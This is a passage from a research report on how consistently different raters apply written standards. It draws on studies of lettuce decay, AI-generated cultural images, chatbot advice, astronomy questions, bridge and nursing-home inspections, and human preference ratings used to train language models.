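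The checklists are probably much of the reason the research assistants could do the rating at all. Someone with little biology could not say what a complete answer should contain, but the biologists had already written that down. The assistants still had to recognise a point when an answer worded it differently, which may have caused some of their error.

### Decay in bags of lettuce

Raters need much less help when they can see the property they are judging. In *Accuracy, reliability, and timing of visual evaluations of decay in fresh-cut lettuce* (Simko and Hayes, 2018), five experienced and four inexperienced raters estimated the decay in 90 transparent bags of cut lettuce. The experienced raters had done such ratings on at least ten occasions, while the others had taken part in no more than two experiments and received brief training. A score of 3, for example, meant that about 30% of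 the visible tissue had decayed. Everyone rated every bag twice, with no time limit.

The simple written standard defined decay as water-soaked tissue and required raters to ignore browning, pink discolouration and other blemishes. This exclusion serves the same purpose as telling a foundry inspector which surface marks are harmless.

The researchers measured agreement with Lin's concordance coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical. It is the ordinary correlation multiplied by a penalty for systematic differences. If one rater always scored 2 points above another, and both sets of scores had a standard deviation of 3, their correlation would be 1 but their concordance would be 18 / (18 + 4), or about 0.82.

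| | Experienced | Inexperienced |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with own earlier rating | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Agreement between raters | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Ratings far from the reference | 2.1% | 9.4% |

The newcomers were fairly consistent with themselves but differed more from one another. This suggests that each had their own idea of what 30% or 60% decay looks like, a difference that calibration can reduce. Most of the aberrant ratings were for bags in the middle of the scale, where the amount of decay is hardest to judge.

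These figures are high partly because the bags ranged from no decay to complete decay, and a wide range makes high concordance easier to achieve. "Accuracy" also has a weaker meaning here than usual, because the researchers had no independent measurement of the 90 bags and instead compared each rater with the average of the other eight. This comparison would not have shown whether all nine overestimated moderate decay. In the team's earlier work, however, visual ratings correlated strongly with sorting the leaf pieces by hand and with instrument readings, so a large shared error seems unlikely.

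Simko and Hayes recommend training new raters with examples from the middle of the scale and giving them standard area diagrams, which show known percentages of damage. They also suggest letting newcomers consult experienced raters while rating. None of these measures involves a longer definition of decay. The newcomers knew what to look for but needed help estimating how much there was.

### Canes, drums and boats in AI-generated images

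A property can also be easy to see but mean little to someone who doesn't know how the object should look. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, held workshops with people who had that knowledge from experience: 10 blind and partially sighted people in the UK, 9 people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and 8 from neighbouring Kerala. The participants discussed real and AI-generated pictures of six objects, and the researchers turned their comments into a rubric of yes/no criteria for each object.

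One of the objects was a guide cane, which a blind person holds diagonally across the body to detect obstacles. Its rubric has seven criteria, and an image must meet all of them to pass. The cane must be a long stick with a tip at the bottom, its body "must have sections that are a white color", and it must not be deformed. The rubric rules out curved handles, wooden walking sticks and decorative stripes like those on a candy cane.

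The criterion about white is badly worded, because a rater who sees an entirely white cane might hesitate over whether it has white "sections". The intended answer is almost certainly yes, and most raters would probably guess that, but "the cane must be at least partly white" would remove the doubt.

The ban on decorative stripes is harder to clarify. Some real canes carry red reflective tape, and the workshop participants, who had the relevant experience, disagreed about whether a picture of such a cane was appropriate. The researchers therefore left tape out of the rubric, but a rater may still see a white cane with bands of red tape and have to decide whether they are decorative stripes. The criterion is underspecified, and an editor cannot fix its wording until someone decides whether the tape is acceptable.

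The researchers then applied the rubrics to 50 new images of each object. The person who scored each set had run the workshops for that object and led the writing of its rubric, so these scores show what a rubric's author can do with it. GPT-4o judged the same images from the written criteria alone, which is all a newcomer would have. It is a poor substitute for a lay person, but its results give some idea of what the text conveys by itself.

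| Object | Passed by the researcher | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 0.67 |
| Pallanguzhi, a board game | 18% | 12% | 78% | 0.14 |
| Chundan Vallam, a racing boat | 0% | 17% | 83% | 0.00 |

The kappas in the last column follow from the other figures. Agreement is almost the same for the cane and the boat, but for the boat it is no better than chance. The researcher rejected every picture of the boat, so any judge that rejected 83% of them at random would have agreed with the researcher just as often.

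Agreement varied widely between criteria. GPT-4o matched the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, despite that criterion's clumsy wording. Agreement was only 43% on the shape of the boat's stern, 46% on whether a drum's head was made of the right material, and 39% on whether braille dots formed a valid pattern. A person who had never seen the boat would have similar trouble judging the stern, because the picture alone doesn't show whether its shape is right. A photograph of a real boat beside the criterion would probably help more than another sentence.

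The participants' experience also kept mistakes out of the rubrics. The researchers asked GPT-4o to write its own rubric for a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille. That rubric required a display for visual feedback, which the blind people who use the device cannot see. As with the generated rubrics in RubricBench, a rater who did not know the subject would have little reason to question this requirement.

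For 33% of the workshop images, however, even the experienced participants disagreed about whether the picture was appropriate. When a researcher applied the finished rubrics to those images, the ratings matched the majority's opinion more than 80% of the time, but this test favors the rubrics because the same opinions had shaped them.

### Advice that lay raters could score

The strongest result for non-experts comes from *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026), a study of AI advice that comforts a person without helping them. Ariel and Laban wrote 230 scenarios, such as someone in debt who wants to invest, and collected 4,134 answers from 18 language models. The two authors, a physician and a researcher in human-centred AI, scored every answer.

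They then recruited two people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to score 191 of the answers. These raters saw the same descriptions of the score levels as the authors, along with four worked examples, and took a comprehension check before they started. They rated each answer from 0 to 3 on how far it advanced the user's goal and how far emotional support had replaced useful content. Some scenarios also contained a fact that made the user's plan unworkable, and for these the raters scored how the answer dealt with it:

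| Score | What the answer does with the obstacle |
|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores it |
| 1 | Mentions it but plays it down |
| 2 | Names it as a real barrier, though the advice may not take it into account |
| 3 | Names it and adjusts the advice |

In the rubric's example, a user with $12,000 of credit card debt at 24% interest asks which cryptocurrencies to buy. One answer recommends some, mentions the debt, and suggests starting with a small investment is still reasonable. This answer scores 1 for the obstacle. A rater can reach that score by comparing the answer with the four descriptions.

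| Quadratic-weighted kappa on 191 answers | Goal | Obstacle | Emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters' average against the authors' | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| One lay rater against the other | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| One author against the other | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The lay raters agreed with the authors about as closely as the authors agreed with each other. Individual lay raters' kappas with the authors ranged from 0.77 to 0.90. The figures for the obstacle cover only the 96 answers to scenarios that had an obstacle.

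Judging emotional support was the hardest of the three tasks, and the rubric gives raters a procedure for it. They mentally delete every sentence that adds no information, then look at what remains. If a solid answer remains, the score is 0 or 1. If almost nothing remains, the score is 3. This replaces an overall impression with a series of smaller decisions, although raters can still disagree about which sentences to delete.

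The authors themselves disagreed during an early round of scoring. One treated a sentence praising the user's courage as validation, while the other thought it set the context. They scored that answer 3 and 1, and afterwards added guidance based on the proportion of sentences left. They also disagreed about a training plan that ignored the user's diabetes. The physician gave the plan 0 for advancing the goal because it could cause harm, and his colleague gave it 2 because it contained practical steps. They then capped the score for such advice at 1. The authors had therefore resolved some of the cases on which newcomers would have disagreed before the lay raters saw the rubric.

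The rubric also removes most of the need for specialist knowledge. Under its manual, raters judge whether an answer addresses the user's goal and record factual errors separately, so a confident but false answer can still score 2 or 3. The manual also lists each scenario's obstacles and instructs raters not to look for others, though it is not clear that the lay raters saw this list. The high kappas therefore show that lay people can judge whether an answer deals with a stated problem, but not that they can tell whether the answer's medical or legal advice is correct.

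The two raters also answered a plain yes/no question about whether the chatbot had put being nice ahead of being useful. They agreed on 172 of the 191 answers, a kappa of about 0.75. The rubric may have contributed little to this agreement, since most people may already recognise this fault without much instruction. But the raters answered the question in the same survey as the rubric, which may have taught them what to notice. A third group that saw no rubric would have shown whether it did.

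### Astronomy questions that they could not

Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, reports a much worse result. The study tests whether computer systems can pose good research questions. It gives a system only the astronomy papers published before a certain date, then checks whether later research took up the questions the system produced.

The rater reads each question alongside summaries of later papers and chooses two labels. The first indicates whether the later work answered the question, partly addressed it, posed the same question without resolving it, or did not address it. The second indicates the status of the assumption behind the question, for example whether later findings supported, weakened or refuted it.

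A non-expert and a commissioned team of professional annotators labelled the same 90 questions without knowing which system had produced each one. They agreed on 41% to 44% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.17 for each of the two decisions. The written instructions included worked examples and specified the order of the decisions.

One question in the study shows why this is difficult. It concerned an earlier claim that a planet outside the solar system has much less water in its atmosphere than expected from the Sun's composition. Three later analyses contradicted the claim. The correct labels are "answered" and "refuted", because the rules count overturning a question's assumption as answering it. To choose these labels, a rater has to work out from the summaries that a newly measured abundance of water is inconsistent with the old one, and remember that rule, which many people would find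 odd.

The boundary between "answered" and "partly addressed" is harder still to judge. It depends on whether the new work leaves the central issue open, which is rarely stated in a summary. A non-expert can see that a paper discusses the same planet and the same gas, but under the instructions a similar topic isn't enough. Such similarities misled even an automated judge. When Mao paired each question with papers found for a different question, GPT-4.1 still classified 18 of the 90 as having received attention.

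The gap between 0.17 and 0.9 does not directly measure how much harder astronomy is, because the two studies calculated agreement differently. Ariel and Laban used a weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements less than large ones. On their scale, a one-point difference counts a ninth as much as a three-point difference. The astronomy study used ordinary kappa, which counted "answered" against "partly addressed" as a complete disagreement. Ariel and Laban also chose a sample with roughly equal numbers of good and bad answers, which tends to raise kappa. But the choice of statistic cannot explain the whole gap, because in the advice study Ariel and Laban gave identical scores to between 81% and 88% of all the answers, about twice the rate at which the astronomy raters chose the same label.

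It is also hard to draw conclusions about expertise from the two astronomy raters. The non-expert was the first author of one of the submissions being tested, and might have recognised some of the questions even with the names removed. Professional annotators are used to careful labelling, but they are not necessarily astronomers. Their kappa with GPT-4.1 was also lower on the 31 questions where they felt surest (0.11) than overall (0.26). With no reliable reference, the study can't show which rater was wrong, and Mao concludes that the labels themselves are at fault.

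### Why the results differ

Lay raters did best when they could see the evidence for a score. They could see wet lettuce through the bag, and they could read the words an answer used to play down a debt. On a web page, some of the evidence is hidden in the code. In the astronomy study, raters could read the summaries but could not see their significance.

A rubric can supply some of the knowledge that non-experts lack. For every answer, RAND's research assistants had a checklist from biologists of what a specialist would look for. The astronomy raters had no similar list showing which result would settle which question, and an astronomer would have needed about as long to write one as to label the questions.

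Designers can also narrow the standard until lay people can apply it, as the advice study did by setting factual errors aside. This is sensible as long as somebody checks the facts, but people may later treat the scores as a verdict on the advice as a whole. Fluent language can also hide errors from lay raters, and crowd workers have ranked translation systems quite differently from professional translators.

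The effect of preparation is harder to judge. Both the advice raters and the astronomy raters had worked examples, but only the advice raters succeeded. The essay graders practised and the biology graders did not, yet their errors were similar in size. None of these studies randomly assigned raters to be trained or untrained, and each pair of groups also differed in the task. Preparation probably works best when raters already have the knowledge and need to learn where the boundaries are, as was the case for the lettuce raters.

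The people who wrote a standard often supplied the reference scores too. In the advice benchmark, the same people devised the rubric, scored all the answers and chose the examples that taught the lay raters. This fairly tests whether others can reproduce their judgement, but the lay raters would have learned any mistake in that judgement along with the rubric. A specialist who had no part in writing the rubric would be a better check.

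Outside the WCAG studies, the conclusions rest on very few people. The lettuce study had four inexperienced raters, RAND had three for each task, the advice study had two and the astronomy study had one. Having many items does not make up for this, because two people scoring 191 answers show quite precisely how those two people score, but very little about the next person an organisation might hire. Even among the four lettuce raters, the share of aberrant ratings ranged from 6.1% to 15.6%. An organisation that planned to employ thirty raters would probably learn more, for the same budget, from ten people scoring 40 items each than from two people scoring 200 each.

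## Studies of working inspectors

Working inspectors have training, colleagues to ask, and a good idea of what ordinary work looks like, all of which lay raters usually lack. If inspectors can't agree on what a criterion means, lay raters given the same text will probably struggle at least as much. But inspectors may also disagree because some of them missed the defect, and better wording will not help much with that.

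### Bridges and the levels of a condition scale

American inspectors rate three main parts of a highway bridge from 0 to 9: the deck that carries the traffic, the superstructure that holds up the deck, and the substructure of piers and abutments underneath. The Texas Department of Transportation's manual, *Definition of Condition Ratings*, describes these ratings as "objective and not opinions".

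The Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001) does not support that description. The agency had 49 working inspectors from 25 states complete ten tasks at seven bridges. In the six routine inspection tasks, each inspector rated the bridge's three main parts. The agency's summary reports that ratings covered a range of up to five values, while the full report gives an average of between four and five different values for each part and a maximum of six. The researchers predicted that 68% of ratings would fall within one point of the average and 95% within two.

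A one-point difference can move a bridge from "fair" to "poor" condition. Under current federal rules, a bridge is fair if its lowest rating is 5 or 6 and poor if its lowest rating is 4 or less.

According to the Federal Highway Administration, at least 48% of the individual ratings must have been wrong, whatever the correct ratings were. Each part has only one correct rating, so even if the most common rating was always correct, every other rating was wrong. Measured against the agency's reference ratings, 58% were wrong.

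Inspectors also avoided the ends of the scale. They tended to rate parts in good condition too low and parts in poor condition too high, so many of the ratings fell between 5 and 7. Some inspectors rated higher than others across different parts of a bridge, but correcting for differences in severity would not undo the bunching in the middle, because severity shifts an inspector's ratings in only one direction.

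The agency suggested that inspectors had difficulty expressing what they saw "in terms of the verbiage used in the Condition Rating system". The table shows why this is plausible. Its older wording comes from *Structural Condition Ratings for Bridges*, and its newer wording from *SNBI Section 7*, Olson and Gould's (2024) training slides for inspectors in Indiana. The older coding guide was to expire at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Questions and Answers on the Specification for the National Bridge Inventory*.

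| Rating | Older wording, shortened | Newer wording, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 7, good | Some minor problems | Some minor defects |
| 6, satisfactory | Some minor deterioration of structural elements | Widespread minor or isolated moderate defects |
| 5, fair | Main elements sound, perhaps with minor section loss, cracking, spalling or scour | Some moderate defects, with no effect on strength or performance |
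| 4, poor | Advanced section loss, deterioration, spalling or scour | Widespread moderate or isolated major defects, with an effect on strength or performance |

(Section loss is the thinning of a structural member, spalling is concrete breaking away from the surface, and scour is water washing away the ground around a foundation.)

In the older wording, the word "minor" appears at three neighbouring levels. A small crack in a beam could be a minor problem, minor deterioration or minor cracking, so it could fit a 7, a 6 or a 5. No level covers damage between "minor" and "advanced". The descriptions also don't specify how much of the bridge the damage must cover, so one inspector might give a low rating because of a single bad patch while another averages it with the sound concrete around it.

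However, every inspector in the study used the same scale, so the results can't show how much of the spread came from its wording. Ratings varied most for parts in poorer condition, whereas the repeated "minor" should cause the most disagreement about parts in fairly good condition. The agency's staff also noticed that most inspectors had no systematic way of arriving at a rating, and few used tools to take measurements or test the concrete. The agency recommended revising the scale and called for more work to identify the sources of the errors.

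Inspectors' experience and general education had little connection with their ratings, although formal training in bridge inspection was among the factors that appeared most often in the researchers' statistical models. Inspectors agreed less about the secondary parts of a bridge, which they may not normally rate. This suggests that they rated the familiar parts partly from habit, which a lay rater would not have.

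### What the newer bridge scale clarifies

The newer scale separates how bad a defect is from how much of the bridge it affects. As Olson and Gould explain, a minor defect has begun but is not yet significant. A moderate defect is significant but does not affect strength or performance, while a major defect affects one or the other. An "isolated" defect occurs in one or a few concentrated places, a "widespread" one occurs in many separate areas, and "some" covers everything in between. Some definitions apply only to particular materials. For example, exposed reinforcing steel is a minor defect if it has not measurably thinned, and a moderate one if it has.

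These definitions would help a newcomer, but the rater must still decide how to combine defects. In one of Olson and Gould's exercises, a bridge deck has three damaged areas of about 40, 100 and 130 square feet. Each is an isolated moderate defect, which alone would mean a 6. Olson and Gould treat them together as "some moderate defects", so their answer is 5. A newcomer might reasonably count three patches as "a few concentrated places" and rate the deck a 6.

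Widespread moderate damage to a deck also falls between two levels. It is too extensive for a 5, but the description of a 4 includes an effect on strength or performance, which moderate damage by definition does not have. A short note saying whether extent or strength takes priority would settle this.

Olson and Gould expect bridges in good condition to receive higher ratings under the new wording, and deteriorated bridges slightly lower ones. This might reduce the bunching in the middle, but it would not show that inspectors agree more. To test agreement, someone would have to send several inspectors to the same bridges again.

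### Cracks that inspectors did not find

The highway study also included two in-depth inspections, in which inspectors looked for and recorded specific defects. One bridge had small signs of cracking in its welds at seven places. Inspectors had more than 300 opportunities to report one and did so 12 times, or 3.9%. Seven of the 44 inspectors made all 12 reports. *Visual Inspection of Highway Bridges* (Graybeal, Phares and Rolander, 2002) reports more generally that inspectors were likely to note widespread defects and unlikely to detect local ones.

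Inspectors had to notice a crack and write it down, not choose a level on the condition scale, so the scale's wording can't explain this. The inspectors who found cracks stood closer to the welds, looked at them from more angles and were more likely to use a flashlight. About 40% of inspectors gave many of the critical welds only a cursory look. An instruction to examine each weld up close with a light might have helped these inspectors, whereas a better definition of a crack would not have.

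The inspectors who gave the most consistent condition ratings found slightly fewer defects in the in-depth inspections than the group as a whole.

A later study focused on detection alone. For her doctorate at Purdue University, Campbell, in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members*, analysed 30 hands-on inspections of full-size bridge specimens with fatigue cracks, which repeated loading causes in steel. The researchers knew where the cracks were, so they could count misses without relying on another inspector's opinion. Campbell then estimated how the chance of finding a crack depends on its length. A common form of this relationship is:

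log [P / (1 − P)] = α + β log(a)

P is the probability that an inspector finds a crack of length a, and α and β are numbers estimated from the results. Suppose inspectors find half of all 20 mm cracks and 90% of all 80 mm cracks. The formula then predicts that they will find 75% of 40 mm cracks and 25% of 10 mm cracks. An organisation can use such a curve to work out how large a crack must be before inspectors will reliably find it. But the curve covers only real cracks, so an inspector who reported a crack at every weld would have a perfect curve.

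Campbell found large differences between inspectors, and personal characteristics and working conditions explained only a small part of them. She therefore recommended qualifying inspectors by testing their performance. In a related report, *Probability of detection study for visual inspection of steel bridges*, Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019) point out that American rules cover inspectors' training and certification but put very little emphasis on testing whether an inspector can identify defects in the field.

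The same distinction applies to small manufactured parts. *Visual inspection reliability for precision manufactured parts* (See, 2015) describes an experiment by Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. One of its aims was to learn whether inspectors' confidence in their decisions could guide repeat inspections. In principle, this should work better for errors of judgement than for errors of search. An inspector who sees a scratch and can't decide whether it is too deep will probably report low confidence, and a colleague can then look at the part, but an inspector who never noticed the scratch may pass the part with complete confidence.

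In another bridge task, teams of inspectors dragged chains over a concrete deck, listened for the sound of separated layers, and drew the damaged areas on a plan. The agency's own survey found damage in about 19% of the deck, and only 5 of 22 teams came within five percentage points of this figure. The instructions were unclear about how to draw the damaged areas. Some teams traced the outline of each area, while others drew a rectangle around it and so tended to report more damage. One more sentence of instruction would have removed this difference.

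Combining the teams' drawings helped more than averaging their totals. The average was 13%, well below the reference. Together, the teams marked 69% of the deck as damaged, but the areas that at least five teams marked made up 21% and matched the agency's map fairly well. A cut-off of three teams would have given 40%. The researchers could see which cut-off worked because they had the reference map, but an organisation without one would not know which to choose.

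### Precise rules and broad standards in nursing homes

Precise rules did not seem to make nursing home inspections consistent, although the bridge study suggests making vague criteria more precise. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, compared Australia with the United States. Australia had replaced its requirements with 31 broad standards in 1987, while most US inspectors checked more than a thousand federal and state regulations. The paper uses "standard" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a goal set without specifying how to reach it, whereas a rule tells people what to do in a given situation. One Australian standard required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another called for a homelike environment.

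The Braithwaites had expected such standards to be impossible to apply consistently. To check, they placed an independent rater, an experienced nurse, alongside the official team of two or three inspectors in 50 nursing homes across two states. The nurse and the team rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required" without discussing it, then compared their ratings.

The nurse and the team gave identical ratings for a homelike environment in 88% of homes. The nurse's and the team's totals across all 31 standards had a reliability of 0.93, though a total is usually more reliable than its parts. After the two sides discussed their reasons, agreement on the homelike environment rose to 94% and the reliability of the total to 0.96. Disagreements were due about equally to differences in information and differences in interpretation.

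The American studies that the Braithwaites reviewed had much worse results:

| Place | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, 20 homes | State team, then a federal team about a month later | Both teams cited 8% of the deficiencies that either found |
| New York and Massachusetts, 13 homes | Two teams at the same time | Both teams cited 58% of the deficiencies |
| Tennessee, 21 homes | Official team, then a second team after a one-day gap | The second team cited 25% of the regulations that the official team had cited |

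The delay may explain some of the Wisconsin result. But homes normally fix problems after an inspection, so the second team should have found fewer, and in both Wisconsin and Tennessee it found more.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the Australian ones, because they leave out all the regulations that neither team cited. Suppose two teams check 500 regulations and each cites 20, but only 5 of their citations are the same. Together they cite 35 regulations, so they agree on 14% by the American measure, but on 94% by the Australian measure, which also counts the 465 regulations that both teams passed. Kappa for the same ratings is only 0.22, so the American inspections could still be unreliable. But the choice of measure makes the difference between the American and Australian results look larger than it is.

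Chance agreement does not explain the Australian results so easily. For 12 of the 31 standards, inspectors found that fewer than half the homes met the requirement. The independent nurse was also no more likely to agree with the team about passes than about failures.

### How more rules could mean less agreement

The Braithwaites observed 44 inspections in the United States and 59 in Australia. They think the main problem was that American inspectors had too many rules to keep in mind. Inspectors forgot some rules and repeatedly used a few they knew. One said they used about 10% of the state regulations again and again. Nurses tended to find nursing problems and pharmacists pharmacy problems.

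Inspectors often decided that something was wrong and then looked for a regulation to cite, instead of going through the rules one by one. Improper use of restraints might break separate rules on restraints, doctors' orders, residents' choices and freedom of movement. One team might cite all of these, while another cited only the first it found. The team leader then marked the remaining rules as met, often without reading them.

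A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each team notices only a fraction p of the rules that a home has broken, independently of the other team, but applies those rules perfectly. The share of all cited violations that both teams cite is then:

p² / [1 − (1 − p)²] = p / (2 − p)

If each team notices 95% of the broken rules, both will cite about 90% of the violations that either cites. If each notices 60%, the overlap falls to 43%, even though both teams understand every rule. Making each rule more precise would not increase the overlap, and could reduce it if the extra precision required more rules.

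An Australian team had 31 standards to rate, few enough that it could discuss the evidence for every one. It also had to explain its ratings to the home's managers, so it could not easily mark a standard as met without checking.

Detailed inspection procedures caused similar problems in the United States. When a new procedure required long interviews with residents, inspectors asked the early questions properly but improvised the rest once they ran out of time or the resident got tired. On another occasion, four nurses choosing which residents to examine spent 37 minutes debating whether group therapy counted as physical therapy.

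Inspectors also used discretion when a precise rule did not serve its purpose. In Chicago, an inspector found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms that shared a toilet, which the regulations prohibited. Neither resident could use the toilet, and moving either would have been upsetting. The inspector ignored the violation but warned the managers that a colleague might cite it. Although the rule was clear, inspectors could reach different results because one of them thought it pointless in this case.

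### Whether the nursing-home comparison supports broad criteria

The two countries differed in much besides the number of rules. Australian homes were smaller, and their inspectors worked in small teams. Tennessee's official teams averaged almost nine people from a range of professions. American inspectors also had to gather evidence that could withstand a legal challenge, while the Australian industry rarely brought such challenges to court. In Australia, 93% of directors of nursing had taken a course on the new standards.

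The studies also differed in design. The Australian study used only two independent raters, both chosen for their experience, who visited at the same time as the official team. Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledge that all the samples were small and that their hypothesis "may simply not be true". They compared inspectors only within the same state and suspected serious inconsistencies between Australian states.

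They also consider whether the result is a statistical artefact, since an inspector with 500 rules has many more ways to file a problem under the wrong one. They answer that the inconsistency would still be a defect of the system, because it affects nursing homes in the same way whatever its source. That is reasonable if each citation has separate consequences. But if an organisation only wants to know whether a home mistreats its residents, two teams that file the same mistreatment under different rules have not disagreed about that.

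Australian inspectors also agreed more partly because they looked less closely. American inspectors watched staff give out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, but Australian inspectors did not detect such problems in the initial visits. Two Australian inspectors who asked how a home managed residents' money would probably reach the same conclusion. A third who audited the accounts might find fraud that both had missed, which would make the ratings more accurate but reduce agreement.

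The comparison is stronger evidence against using too many criteria than against using precise ones. Nobody tested 31 precise rules or a thousand vague ones. In an earlier Wisconsin project, American professionals rated the quality of care using 11 criteria, with a reliability of 0.78. This suggests a short list could work well even within one country, though those raters already knew what good care looked like.

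The Australian inspectors also worked out what broad terms such as "privacy" meant by asking residents what the term meant to them and then discussing the answers as a team. Lay raters working alone at home can't do either when they apply "equivalent purpose" to web pages.

A highly structured form does not guarantee that inspectors will interpret its criteria the same way. Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016), in *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, summarise Dutch research in which interpretations varied widely both among hospital inspectors using a loosely structured form and among nursing-home inspectors using a highly structured one.

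### A checklist for some violations but not others

King County, where Ho later ran his trial of peer review, provides a cleaner test of one change to an inspection form. In 2005, its public health department revised the food code and put the violations it classed as critical, about half of the total, on a checklist. For the other half, inspectors continued to write down whatever they remembered and noticed. Daniel Ho, Sam Sherman and Phil Wyman studied the effect in *Do Checklists Make a Difference?* (2018), and the Cato Institute published a summary.

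To separate the checklist's effect from other differences between inspections before and after 2005, the researchers looked only at 15 violations whose content had not changed and for which inspectors had received no new training or instructions. They compared the change in citations for violations on the checklist with the change for those not on it. If citations of listed violations had risen by 3 percentage points and citations of the others by 2, for example, the checklist would have accounted for roughly 1 point. The researchers also compared the same inspectors at the same restaurants, which removed stable differences in severity.

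The data covered 95,087 inspections by 37 inspectors between 2001 and 2009. The checklist had no appreciable effect on how often inspectors cited a violation, and the sample was large enough to rule out even a moderate effect. Making a violation more prominent did have a pronounced effect, even when the violation itself stayed the same.

These results fit the Braithwaites' view that inspectors' attention is limited, though they do not test whether a shorter code would produce more agreement. Listing a familiar item among many others may help inspectors little, but they may still respond when the form draws their attention to it. According to the Cato Institute's summary, checklists probably help by simplifying the work and focusing it on the highest risks.

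The result may not apply to newcomers. All 37 inspectors worked both before and after the revision, so they already knew the items. A checklist could still help lay raters, who may not know, for example, that empty alt text can be correct.

### Hospital inspectors and unclear categories

In 2013, the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health care in England, began testing hospital inspections that relied less on a detailed checklist and more on expert judgement. Inspectors sorted evidence into five broad domains (safety, effectiveness, caring, responsiveness and leadership) and rated each service as "outstanding", "good", "requires improvement" or "inadequate".

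Boyd and colleagues gave inspectors ten short descriptions taken from earlier inspection reports. Each inspector chose a domain and a rating for each description, and 286 inspectors completed all ten. The researchers then simulated groups by combining individual answers, mainly by majority vote.

| Krippendorff's alpha | Individual inspectors | Simulated groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of domain | 0.34 | 0.55 |
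| Choice of rating | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Inspectors disagreed more about the domains than about the ratings, although the two rows are not strictly comparable, because only the ratings are ordered and so allow small disagreements. For one description, 51% of inspectors chose "requires improvement" and 48% chose "good".

Taking a majority vote would do little to make ratings of that description more consistent. Two groups of five inspectors would reach the same result only about half the time, much like two individuals. Voting helps far more when most inspectors already agree. If 93% of inspectors rated a description "good", two individuals would agree about 87% of the time, and two groups of five about 99%.

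The simulation left out the discussions that real inspection teams have. Boyd and colleagues observed useful challenges in some of these discussions, but others had too little time, uneven participation, or views that became more polarised. The discussions also focused on ratings, although the teams were having more trouble with the domains.

Inspectors said the domains were difficult because the same evidence could fit several of them. A hospital without translators, for example, responds poorly to patients who don't speak English, but it may also treat them less safely and less effectively. All three domains are reasonable choices, so a more detailed definition of "safety" would not be enough. The rubric would also need a rule for such evidence, such as counting it under every domain it fits or only under the one with the most serious consequences. When the researchers merged effectiveness,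 caring and responsiveness in their analysis, alpha for groups of five rose to 0.72, but with only ten descriptions they could not rule out chance.

The rating levels also caused problems. Some inspectors objected that every service "requires improvement", since even a good one should try to get better. Others described an "outstanding" hospital as one they would travel 100 miles to use. In one team, an inspector thought a department could not be "good" after three serious, preventable incidents in six months, while a colleague wanted to give it credit for excellent measures to prevent another. The regulator had clarified that ratings should reflect current quality rather than recent action, but some inspectors took improvement into account anyway because they thought the policy might do harm. Some of the physics teaching assistants also chose not to follow their rubric.

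Professional background explained little of the variation, and more experienced raters sometimes disagreed more. An organisation can't count on experience alone to make its raters consistent when the categories are unclear.

### Changes that arrive together

These field studies usually cannot show which inspector is right. Nobody can open up a working bridge to establish its true condition rating, and no measurement can settle whether a nursing home respects residents' dignity. The bridge study used ratings from the agency's own staff as its reference, while the hospital study had no reference judgements at all. The Purdue researchers avoided this problem by using specimens with known cracks, but only for a defect that is either present or absent, and their method would not show whether a damaged deck should be rated 5 or 6.

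The effect of wording is also hard to isolate because organisations rarely change a standard on its own. Australia introduced its nursing-home standards together with new courses and a new inspection process. The English regulator changed its categories and its inspection teams at the same time. American bridge inspectors are receiving training along with the new condition scale, so if their ratings become more consistent, the new definitions may be only part of the reason. Ho, Sherman and Wyman could isolate the effect of the checklist in King County because some violations happened to keep the same content, but they could count only how many violations inspectors cited, not how many citations were correct.

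## How reliable human ratings of AI model outputs are

AI developers use human ratings to train and check their models. A company typically shows someone two or more answers to the same request and records which one they prefer. It then trains a second model to predict these preferences and uses the predictions to adjust the original model.

### What "helpful" meant in 2022

OpenAI described this process in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It hired about 40 contractors, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Under its instructions, a helpful answer should "follow the user's intention, and help the user solve their task", for example by answering the question the user meant to ask and avoiding rambling. Like "equivalent purpose", this requires the rater to work out what someone else was trying to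 do.

The contractors also had to judge whether answers were truthful and harmless. When they rated training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluations, it told them that truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness for most tasks, but they could prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. The same answer could therefore deserve different ranks under the two sets of instructions.

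OpenAI stopped asking contractors whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because they had to speculate too much about how people would use the answer. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected group.

The contractors who produced OpenAI's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the company's screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. All 19 contractors who answered a survey said the instructions made their task clear, so raters can find instructions clear and still apply them differently.

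Anthropic gave its raters much less guidance. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the company largely let crowd workers decide what "helpful" meant. It told them that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to check many facts. They often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Anthropic chose its regular workers mainly by how well they wrote, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. Its researchers agreed with the workers about 63% of the time.

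In a choice between two answers without ties, chance agreement is 50%, so 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26 and 72.6% to about 0.45. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's 63% is agreement between researchers and crowd workers, OpenAI's 72.6% is agreement among contractors, and the companies used different requests. Anthropic's method was also closer to what Röttger and colleagues call the descriptive paradigm, in which disagreement isn't necessarily a mistake.

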